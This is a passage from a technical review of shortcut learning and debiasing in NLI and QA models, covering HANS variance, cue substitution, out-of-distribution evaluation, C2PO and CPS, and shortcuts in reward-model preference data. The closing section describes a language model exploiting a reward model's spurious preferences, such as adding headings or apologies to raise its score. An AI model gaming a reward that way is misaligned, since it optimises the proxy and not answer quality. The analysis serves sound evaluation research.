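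This design tests whether a new head does better without the shortcut. It cannot test whether an encoder learns better task features when training discourages it from encoding the shortcut, which is the main promise of methods such as DCT. For that, the removal has to happen during training. One way is to add a penalty on the distance between the average vectors of examples with and without the shortcut, calculated separately for each label $y$:

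$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{y}\big\lVert\mu^{(y,\text{with})}-\mu^{(y,\text{without})}\big\rVert^2$$

Researchers would scale the vectors to a fixed length so the model could not reduce the penalty by shrinking them. They would train on the same examples at several values of $\lambda$, starting from zero. UNMASK's Python tests could supply the shortcut labels. As a control, they would apply the same penalty to a property unrelated to the shortcut, such as verb tense.

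Researchers would then have to use probes to confirm that the penalty worked, because Kumar and colleagues found that both adversarial training and repeated projection can fail to remove the intended property. If removing shortcut information makes models more robust, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs should rise as overlap becomes harder to detect, without an equal fall on the entailed pairs. The tense penalty should have no such effect. If HANS accuracy doesn't change, the gains from DCT probably come from something other than removing shortcut information.

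The experiment would need about 28 runs per condition, far more than UNMASK's three, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. This assumes a standard deviation of four points, which is about what was observed for product of experts on HANS.

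## What gains on challenge sets show

Most of the evidence for debiasing methods is higher scores on challenge sets such as HANS, where word overlap points to the wrong label for half the pairs. A higher score on those pairs shows that a model follows word overlap less often on similar sentences, but it is much weaker evidence that the model understands language better.

BERT's results in UNMASK show how narrow a gain can be. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI with product of experts, its accuracy rose by 11.4 points on HANS but only from 80.1% to 80.2% on SNLI. On the three parts of Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool earlier models, the debiased BERT scored 23%, 28% and 30%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

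### Baselines nine points apart

Even without debiasing, HANS scores for BERT fine-tuned on MNLI vary widely between papers. Lyu and colleagues report 61.22%, Dou and colleagues 61.1%, and Ravuru and Srivastava 52.41%. The largest gap, 8.8 points, is bigger than DCT's entire gain over ordinary fine-tuning and much bigger than the 3.4 points between the best and worst of the four debiasing methods that Lyu and colleagues compared.

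Such differences make it hard to rank methods across papers.

| Method | Source | Ordinary fine-tuning | After debiasing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DePro | Dou and colleagues | 61.1 | 70.3 | 9.2 |
| DCT | Lyu and colleagues | 61.2 | 68.3 | 7.1 |
| Product of experts with inverse weights | Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4 | 65.0 | 12.6 |

Product of experts ranks last by final accuracy but first by gain over its baseline. Neither ranking is fair, because a low baseline lowers the final score but also leaves more room for improvement.

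The problem also affects comparisons within a paper if the scores for other methods come from other papers. Several of the scores that Dou and colleagues list for other methods match those in the original papers, which had their own baselines. DePro beats the reweighting method of Clark and colleagues by 1.1 points in final accuracy, but by 2.4 points in gain over each method's own baseline.

### A hundred runs of one model

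Chance accounts for some of these differences. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test data | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | below 0.5 |
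| HANS, non-entailed overlap pairs | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subject-object swaps only | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Passives only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence pairs | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent pairs | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

On MNLI, any two runs agreed on an average of 93.1% of the labels. Yet one run got none of the subject-object swaps right, while another got two thirds. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, so small random differences determine which one training reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later evidence for this explanation. The runs that did well on the overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins (regions of low training loss with higher loss between them).

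The 100 runs have a mean overall HANS score of about 56.7%, averaged across its six parts, which is roughly halfway between the baselines in the three debiasing papers. The non-entailed overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so their standard deviation of 12 points adds about two points of variation to the overall score. Accuracy on these pairs ranges from 5% to 55%, which changes the overall score by 8.3 points, more than DCT gained. But chance alone probably doesn't explain the nine-point difference between papers in averages over several runs. Differences in training, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, probably matter too.

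If overall scores vary by two points between runs, a difference between two methods must be about 4.5 points to be significant at the 5% level with three runs each, or about 2.9 points with five runs each. Many published leads on HANS are smaller than that.

### Why thousands of examples do not steady the score

HANS has 30,000 pairs, which would normally make an accuracy score very precise. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why it does not. Let $c_i$ be 1 if a run classifies example $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The variance of accuracy over $N$ examples, from one run to another, is:

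$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{accuracy})=\frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(c_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(c_i,c_j)\right]$$

The first sum measures how much the prediction on each example varies by itself, and the second measures how much the predictions vary together. Zhou and colleagues found that the second sum dominates on unstable test sets. HANS has 1,000 pairs from each template, so a model that learns to handle one construction changes its answer on hundreds of pairs at once.

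This effect was strong across the 100 runs, where the score had a standard deviation of 12 points. If the 5,000 non-entailed overlap pairs had varied independently around a mean accuracy of 28%, the standard deviation would have been at most 0.6 points. About 14 independent pairs would produce the observed 12 points. Generating more pairs from the same templates would therefore hardly help, but adding new constructions would.

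Zhou and colleagues trained several models with ten random seeds each. The highest and lowest runs differed by about 4 points on HANS and 10 on a test of numerical reasoning. For BERT, variation on HANS was 11 times that on MNLI after adjusting for dataset size. Scores on the hard subset of SNLI, whose examples come from ordinary test data, were about as stable as those on MNLI.

### Choosing settings on the test set

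Researchers normally choose training settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, but this works poorly for challenge sets. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy repeatedly during training and found that accuracies on MNLI and SNLI test sets correlated above 0.95 with each other, but only weakly with accuracy on many challenge sets. Held-out MNLI data therefore gives little guidance about which settings will do best on HANS, and researchers may be tempted to choose them by HANS accuracy instead.

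Choosing the setting with the best average score inflates the result even if all the settings are equally good. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings with three runs each, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points. The best average will exceed the typical one by about 1.8 points through luck alone, and the researcher will report those points as part of the method's gain.

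*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) shows how little of such an advantage may carry over to new data. In its 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT on a paraphrase task, the 15% with the highest validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. If validation scores varied as much, the selected runs would have scored about 1.2 points above average on the validation set.

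Selection on HANS works somewhat differently, because runs differ in which of its constructions they handle. The best run would probably also do well on new pairs from the same templates, but retraining the model with a different seed would, on average, lose the part of the gain that came from luck. Settings chosen on HANS may also suit its templates better than other sentences where word overlap is misleading.

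This concern applies to Learned-mixin, DCT and DePro because of how their designers chose or reported settings. For DePro, Dou and colleagues tried six values for the number of Fourier features and nine for the share of words to keep. If they tested all 54 combinations with five runs each, the best combination could beat the average by about two points by chance. That could explain DePro's lead of 1.1 points over reweighting, but not its gain of 9.2 points.

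### Trading one shortcut for another

After debiasing, a model can rely less on one shortcut but more on another. Ravichander and colleagues built six datasets to test for this. In each, a genuine task determines the label, but the training data also contain two planted cues that predict it. The debiasing method targets one cue and has no information about the other, which the researchers call hidden.

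Three of the tasks use pairs of number sequences:

- Greater number: is the first number in one sequence larger than the first number in the other?
- Number sums: do the first five numbers in one sequence have a larger sum than those in the other?
- Factorisation: do the first five numbers in either sequence have a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13?

The other three use sentences:

- Lexical inference: are two words synonyms or antonyms?
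- Logical inference: given a list of people doing something, is a statement with "and" and "or" true?
- Commonsense inference: whom does a pronoun refer to, as in "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders"?

In the number tasks, the targeted cue is an extra 1 in examples with one label and an extra 2 in examples with the other. The hidden cue is that the two sequences match in the last position for one label and in the second-to-last for the other. The sentence tasks have similar cues. In lexical inference, for example, the targeted cue changes "hate" to "like" or "love" in the sentence "What the group hate most is the sickness." The hidden cue adds an opening such as "What we think" to both sentences. The openings match in entailed pairs and differ in the others.

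Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT normally and with reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation, using five seeds. They measured reliance on a cue as the probability that the model predicts the label associated with it, on test data where the cue and the correct label are unrelated. A value of 0.5 means the cue has no influence, and 1 means the model always predicts the associated label.

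Ordinary training produced strong reliance on the targeted cue, with values from 0.847 to 0.986. Reweighting and product of experts reduced it to between 0.474 and 0.502 on every task, so both methods worked by the usual standard. Confidence regularisation was less consistent, with values from 0.418 to 0.683. The table shows reliance on the hidden cue and accuracy on examples with neither cue.

| Task | Hidden cue, ordinary training | Hidden cue, reweighting | Hidden cue, product of experts | Hidden cue, confidence regularisation | Accuracy without cues, ordinary | Accuracy without cues, best debiased |
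|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Number sums | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Factorisation | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Lexical inference | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Logical inference | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Commonsense inference | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 50.2% | 51.1% |

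On number sums, reweighting cut reliance on the targeted cue from 0.978 to 0.499 but raised reliance on the hidden cue from 0.606 to 0.904. Accuracy without either cue fell from 83.0% to 80.1%. Product of experts removed the targeted cue's influence as well as reweighting did on this task, and it barely increased reliance on the hidden cue.

Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing "consistently increases" reliance on the hidden cue. Their figures show an increase in 15 of 18 cases, including all 12 that used reweighting or product of experts. The three decreases all occurred with confidence regularisation.

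A likely reason is that a model can predict most labels from the targeted cue in ordinary training, so using the hidden cue as well would reduce the loss only slightly. Once debiasing removes the benefit of the targeted cue, the next easiest predictor reduces the loss more. On the greater-number task, that predictor is mostly the numerical comparison itself. On factorisation and commonsense inference, BERT didn't learn the task even with ordinary training. After reweighting or product of experts, its predictions followed the hidden cue almost every time, while its accuracy without cues stayed near 50%.

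If a model switches from the targeted cue to a hidden one, a challenge set that tests only the targeted cue can make the switch look like progress, especially if the hidden cue still predicts the label in that set. Something similar can happen on MNLI, where the weight masks from Meissner and colleagues that helped most on HANS also increased negation errors.

Removing the hidden cue from the training data did not generally help the models learn the task. In a second experiment, where the training data contained only the targeted cue, reweighting raised accuracy on the greater-number task from 86.7% to 95.5%, and product of experts raised it to 95.2%. No method improved accuracy by more than 2.5 points on any other task, and product of experts lowered accuracy on number sums from 85.3% to 69.8%. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing helps when the model can learn the task but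 a shortcut is easier to learn.

In further experiments that varied the training data for lexical inference, reweighting and product of experts worked better with larger datasets. With more wrong labels, ordinary training and confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted cue, while the other methods relied more on the hidden one. Deleting examples that contain the targeted cue worked worst when the cue was common, because few examples remained. The main findings also held for DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model than BERT.

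The experiment uses mostly artificial data with at most two cues, and the debiasing methods are given the exact set of examples that have the targeted cue. In practice, a weak model such as TinyBERT might learn both cues, and debiasing would then target both. The results therefore show that substitution can happen and that it isn't visible in scores on the targeted cue, but they don't show how often it happens on MNLI or FEVER.

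### What a test of feature-level methods would need

Ravichander and colleagues tested only example-level methods, so it is unknown whether feature-level methods also lead models to switch cues, though there is reason to suspect that some do. If the examples that DCT pulls together share a hidden cue that correlates with the label, the encoder can give them similar vectors by encoding that cue. Erasing the targeted cue from a finished representation also doesn't prevent a refitted head from using the hidden one. DePro and Kernel-Whitening do not depend on a list of shortcuts, so they might do better, but nobody seems to have tested them for cue switching.

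The six datasets would suit such a test with a few additions. Researchers would need to train each method in two conditions, one where its bias-only model or cue labels cover only the targeted cue, and one where a general weak model could learn both cues. They would also need to probe the representation for each cue and measure how far predictions follow it, to distinguish a model that no longer encodes the hidden cue from one that encodes it but does not use it. A control model trained without the hidden cue would show how well each method can learn the task when it cannot switch to that cue. Factorisation and commonsense inference would be of little use for measuring task learning unless the starting model can do them.

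### Whether other datasets reveal shortcuts

One response to substitution is to test models on several ordinary datasets from other sources, hoping that at least some of the shortcuts will fail there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether this works for question answering. They used five popular models trained only on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, and trained several more themselves.

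They ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer near words from the question or choosing a name or date of the type the question asks for. To measure reliance, they split the SQuAD validation data into questions that a shortcut can solve and questions that it can't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

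They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. To see whether the other datasets contain the same shortcuts, they also trained a RoBERTa-large model on each dataset and measured how much it relied on those shortcuts.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking ($\tau$) | Average drop in accuracy for a model trained on it |
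|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

(The full table of correlations in the paper gives slightly lower values for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.81 and 0.76.)

Accuracy on NaturalQuestions barely predicts which models rely on shortcuts. The rankings by accuracy and by shortcut reliance put about 55% of pairs of models in the same order ($\tau$ = 0.09), compared with 85% for ordinary SQuAD accuracy. Even a high overall correlation does not guarantee that the top-ranked model is a good choice. Štefánik and colleagues found that the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the most robust model.

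Shortcuts shared between the datasets are part of the explanation. A model trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy as one trained on SQuAD when the shortcuts stopped working. If a shortcut also works in the new dataset, relying on it can raise the out-of-distribution score. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA encourages heavy reliance on shortcuts when used for training and still gives the best ranking when used for evaluation. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions may measure how well a model handles their unusual formats.

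The study compares only about ten models. With so few, $\tau$ must be roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the differences among the top four datasets mean little. The SQuAD result may also be inflated, because the study measures accuracy and shortcut reliance on the same validation examples. The evidence is strongest against treating every unfamiliar dataset as a test of robustness. It applies less to sets such as HANS, whose creators set out to test a specific shortcut.

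### What challenge sets are good for

Challenge sets are easiest to defend as diagnostic tools. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models that could not be distinguished by their MNLI accuracy, but HANS showed that they had learned very different things. On this view, the variation between runs is a finding about the models and a reason to report more runs rather than discard the test.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If a model labels every subject-object swap as entailment, it is not using the distinction between subject and object in that task. A high score could come from using the distinction, from a tendency to answer "non-entailment", or from some other cue in the templates.

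Scoring each construction separately also shows how far an improvement extends. Some of the 100 runs got most of the swaps right, but none got more than 4% of the passives right. A passive pair might have the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" and the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers." A model can therefore improve much on the overlap pairs without learning a general rule about who did what to whom.

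### What a sound evaluation would include

A sound evaluation would test several shortcuts, including some that the debiasing method does not target. For a model trained on MNLI, HANS could test reliance on word overlap, the hard subset could test reliance on hypothesis-only cues, and a set of entailed pairs with negations could show whether the model had switched to relying on negation. Reporting results on entailed and non-entailed pairs separately would show whether a gain comes from a general shift towards one answer.

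Each method also needs many more runs than the usual three to five. If HANS scores vary by two points between runs, detecting a two-point difference with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per method. The baseline and all the rival methods should use the same training recipe and number of runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts of the variance separately, so readers can see how much comes from examples that change together.

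Researchers should choose settings on separate data and fix them before looking at the final test. Performance on held-out MNLI data poorly predicts performance on HANS, so the tuning data should include examples where shortcuts give the wrong answer, ideally with different constructions from those in the test. For a given training dataset, researchers should use the same settings on every challenge set.

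Finally, researchers should edit individual cues without changing the correct label and measure how much the predictions change, as Ravuru and Srivastava did. An evaluation needs this measurement as well as challenge-set scores, because a model can rely less on a shortcut without learning to solve the examples where the shortcut fails. This happened when Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's head.

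## Do current large language models still rely on dataset shortcuts?

Current large language models can still exploit the cues that annotators left in NLI datasets, but they seem able to handle ordinary examples without them. Most debiasing studies use BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by 2026 standards. One view is that the problem fades as pretraining improves, and another is that it changes form, as when a model answers from prior knowledge or rates an answer higher for being long. HANS scores don't seem to be available for the strongest models of late 2026, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and scores for older or smaller models are not a substitute.

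### Why better pretraining should help

The case for the first view rests on the few training examples that contradict a shortcut, such as the 261 MNLI pairs that break the overlap rule. A model trained only on MNLI would have to memorise these pairs or learn the relevant syntax from very little data. A pretrained model may already represent who did what to whom. If so, it only has to learn from the 261 pairs that this information affects the label, and it can then use the information on new sentences.

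Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, and RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS while BERT scored 52.4%, which fits this account. A more direct test would be to delete the 261 pairs and see whether RoBERTa loses its advantage.

Pretraining cannot help in this way if the data contain no counterexamples. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic problems that fit two rules equally well. One rule adds 2 to the first number and the other subtracts 2 from the second, so both give 7 for the pair (5, 9). On new pairs where the rules disagree, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. Small datasets can have almost no counterexamples. A random sample of 10,000 MNLI pairs would contain only about seven of the 261 counterexamples.

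Recent models also do well on new examples that lack the best-known cues. For *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models write hypotheses for them. The models wrote some hypotheses using MNLI's instructions and examples, and others using instructions that ruled out cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those labelled as intended.

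Eight other language models scored 98% to 100% on the 168 MNLI-style pairs and 93% to 98% on the 148 cue-free ones. No model scored more than five points lower without the cues, a difference of about seven pairs. However, the pairs were easy, and the instructions did not target word overlap.

### HANS scores for generative models

The available HANS scores for generative models are much lower. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score for Gemma 3 1B, and *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

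| Model | How it learned the task | HANS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | a few examples in the prompt | 52.3% | *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | prompt without examples | 57.1% | Feng and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | prompt | 65.1% | Feng and colleagues |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | fine-tuning on a small MNLI subset | 69.6% | Gao and colleagues |
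| Qwen 2.5 7B | fine-tuning on a small MNLI subset | 72.2% | Gao and colleagues |

The two fine-tuned models scored about 92% to 93% on MNLI but got only 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right. Both scored slightly below RoBERTa's 74.5% on HANS overall, despite having more than 50 times as many parameters. But RoBERTa was trained on all of MNLI, so its training data included more counterexamples.

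The prompted scores are harder to interpret because a score near 50% could reflect reliance on word overlap, a preference for one answer word or a failure to follow the prompt. Separate results for the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS would help distinguish these possibilities.

### What models can do with damaged text

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested reliance on cues by deleting words. They removed every noun from MNLI and Adversarial NLI (ANLI) and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy survived:

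$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{damaged}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on intact MNLI. Without nouns, it kept 63% of its advantage over guessing, so it still labelled about 68% of the pairs correctly.

The first four columns of figures below show the percentage kept without nouns. The last two show the percentage kept when only nouns and verbs remain, which removes words such as "not" and "never".

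| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New MNLI-style pairs | New cue-free pairs | MNLI-style, nouns and verbs only | Cue-free, nouns and verbs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
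| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, all seven models kept a larger share of their accuracy on the new MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. The opposite was true for every model when only nouns and verbs remained. Model size made little difference to how sensitive the models were to these removals. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger one scored ten points higher on intact ANLI, but both kept almost the same share of their MNLI accuracy without nouns.

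The individual differences are less certain than the overall pattern. With about 150 pairs per style, the gap between two percentages in the table has a standard error of roughly eight points. Three of the eight gaps without nouns exceed two standard errors, as do four of the seven with only nouns and verbs. The models were also tested on the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent experiments would be.

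A model that performs well without nouns is not always using a shortcut. For example, without nouns, the premise "The lawyer was late" and the hypothesis "The lawyer was not late" become "The was late" and "The was not late", which still appear to conflict. A model could reach the right label by comparing them, but it would have a harder time with a contradiction that depended on two nouns.

Removing the premise is a cleaner test because it leaves nothing to compare the hypothesis with. On MNLI, models given only the hypothesis kept 26% to 51% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well their scores ranked the labels. They can therefore exploit the wording of hypotheses even without fine-tuning on MNLI. But a model without the premise can only guess from the wording, so the test does not show how much the wording influences a model that reads both sentences.

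To look for signs that the models had memorised MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also searched for the benchmarks in the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo models they tested. They found 21% of MNLI's premises and about 72% of those in ANLI's first two rounds, but only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses in either benchmark. Models handled damaged text no better when the premise had appeared in this data. Seven of 80 such comparisons were statistically significant, with differences in both directions, and about four would be expected by chance. The new pairs are stronger evidence against memorisation, since none of the models could have seen them.

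On MNLI itself, the evidence for shortcuts comes mainly from three open models. When nouns were removed, these models lost less accuracy on pairs that a simple hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on other pairs, but they lost more on those pairs when only nouns and verbs were kept. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern when nouns were removed, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference.

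Raw accuracy can also mislead, because damaged text often makes a prompted model give the same answer repeatedly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs with the nouns removed. It kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but subtracting each label's average score before choosing the answer raised this to 49%. The table uses this correction for every model except Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, which don't provide the necessary scores.

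### Answering from prior knowledge

A language model may also judge the hypothesis by what it learned in training and ignore the premise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a strong effect of this kind on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with evidence passages. Without the passages, six models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always guessing the most common answer on the three most recent test sets, so the wording probably doesn't reveal the answers. The models most likely used biomedical facts learned in training.

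Knowledge a model has already learned is useful for answering questions but can be a shortcut in fact verification. A model could use this knowledge instead of the evidence to reject the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. It would then fail on a pair whose evidence differed from what it had learned, such as the altered evidence in FEVER-Symmetric. Removing "did not" from the model's representation would not solve this problem.

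Syllogisms can test whether a model judges an argument by its logic or by how believable its conclusion is. For example, "Roses are flowers" is true, but it does not follow from "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water". *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares models' answers with both the validity of each argument and the believability of its conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with validity 99.6% of the time and with believability about 52% of the time. The paper interprets the second figure as a sign that the model struggles to judge believability, but a model that correctly ignored believability would get a similar score if the validity and believability labels matched for about half of the arguments.

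Small models did worse. Llama 3.2 3B's answers matched believability 14.5 points more often than validity, and Llama 3.2 1B's did so 8.5 points more often. These results support the view that stronger models rely less on believability, at least when they are told that only logical form matters.

### Training on valid and flawed reasoning

C2PO (causal-contrastive preference optimisation) trains a language model to prefer a valid chain of reasoning to one that follows a shortcut. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both chains for each training example. For "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", the valid chain might be that the second sentence doesn't follow, because the first gives no information about whether the lawyer called. The flawed chain might be that the second sentence must follow, because all its words appear in the first.

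For an input $x$, let $r^+$ be the valid chain and $r^-$ the flawed one. The method scores each chain by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$, and compares the two scores:

$$S(x,r)=\frac{\beta}{|r|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(r_t\mid x,r_{<t}),\qquad \Delta S=S(x,r^+)-S(x,r^-)$$

$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda\log\sigma(\Delta S)+(1-\lambda)\max(0,\,\delta-\Delta S)^2$$

The first term of the loss rewards a preference for the valid chain over the flawed one, and the second penalises the model until the difference between them reaches the margin $\delta$. With the listed settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=1$, the flawed chain's tokens must be about 22,000 times less probable on average than the valid chain's. Few pairs of fluent texts differ by that much, so the penalty probably applies through most of training.

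C2PO reached 95.9% on HANS with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and 99.6% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Some of the 15,388 training examples come from HANS, so these scores do not show that the models would handle an unfamiliar challenge set. Feng and colleagues kept the training and test examples separate, but HANS repeats its sentence templates. In an earlier experiment, BERT learned to solve nearly all such pairs after McCoy and colleagues added similar ones to its training data.

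C2PO's loss may contribute little on the larger model, where three rival preference-training methods scored between 96.9% and 99.0%. If those methods trained on the same examples as C2PO, as seems intended, most of the improvement came from the data. C2PO had a clearer lead on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, where the best rival scored 86.1%.

The paper also gives two MNLI scores for what appears to be the same 14-billion-parameter model, 98.1% in the main results and 65.9% in a comparison with GPT-4. The other five scores in that comparison match the main results, so one MNLI figure is probably a mistake. Feng and colleagues describe C2PO as suppressing shortcut features, but its loss acts on the probability of the text, and they did not probe the model's internal vectors.

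### Describing the shortcut in words

Gao, Zhang and colleagues instead describe the intended rule and the shortcut in ordinary language. Their method, contrastive prior steering (CPS), uses two short instructions for the whole task. For NLI, one might tell the model to judge what the sentences mean, and the other to judge how many words they share. CPS computes the loss on the correct label three times, once without an instruction ($\mathcal{L}_0$), once with the good one ($\mathcal{L}_+$) and once with the misleading one ($\mathcal{L}_-$):

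$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPS}}=\mathcal{L}_0+\lambda(\mathcal{L}_+-\gamma\mathcal{L}_-),\qquad\gamma=0.1$$

The minus sign makes the model less likely to give the correct label when following the misleading instruction. This discourages it from linking the shortcut with correct answers. At test time, the model receives neither instruction.

| Model | Training | MNLI matched | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, overall |
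|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | ordinary fine-tuning | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | good instruction only | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 | 70.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | CPS | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ordinary fine-tuning | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | good instruction only | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CPS | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 | 74.7 |

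CPS improved accuracy on the non-entailed pairs by 8.3 and 5.2 points and lowered it only slightly on the entailed ones, so the models did not simply answer "entailment" less often. Unlike C2PO, CPS used HANS only for testing. But both models still mislabelled about half of the non-entailed pairs. The paper does not report the spread of these scores, and the overall gains of 3.5 and 2.5 points could be within the variation between runs if these models vary as much as BERT does.

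It is also unclear how much the misleading instruction contributes to the results on HANS. In a separate experiment on toxic comments, training LLaMA on all three versions of each example without the minus sign achieved about 70% of the gain from CPS. The HANS experiment did not include this comparison.

In another experiment, LLaMA learned a shortcut unrelated to annotators' phrasing. It learned to choose among five diagnoses from synthetic medical cases, some of which included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time. A misleading suggestion at test time lowered its accuracy from 65.8% to 37.0%. CPS raised these accuracies to 68.2% and 45.2%, but a misleading suggestion still lowered accuracy by 23 points.

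### Shortcuts in preference data

Many developers train language models with a reward model, which scores the answers that the language model produces. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A standard loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If preferred answers tend to have headings, the reward model can lower its loss by scoring answers with headings higher. A language model trained to maximise that score may then add headings whether or not they improve its answers. This resembles the "did not" shortcut in FEVER, except that it can also change what a model writes.

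Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. They searched each of its six parts for patterns that distinguish preferred from rejected answers.

| Part | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio | Share of matching answers with that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | request for personal information and a refusal phrase | preferred | 161 | 100% |
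| Safety | apologetic words | preferred | 25.5 | 89% |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred | 22.7 | 86% |
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected | 6.11 | 81% |
| Factuality | section headings | preferred | 2.83 | 47% |

The main text reports an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals, but in the detailed results that figure is for a refusal phrase combined with a request for personal information. Apologetic words alone have an odds ratio of 25.5. The exact value of 161 also means little, since the odds ratio would be infinite if every matching answer were preferred. The finite figure probably comes from rounding or a correction for small counts.

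Declining to reveal personal information may be the right response, so a refusal can be legitimate evidence of safety rather than a shortcut, just as "awful" is legitimate evidence that a film review is negative. An apology is easier to call a shortcut, because a refusal can be just as safe without one.

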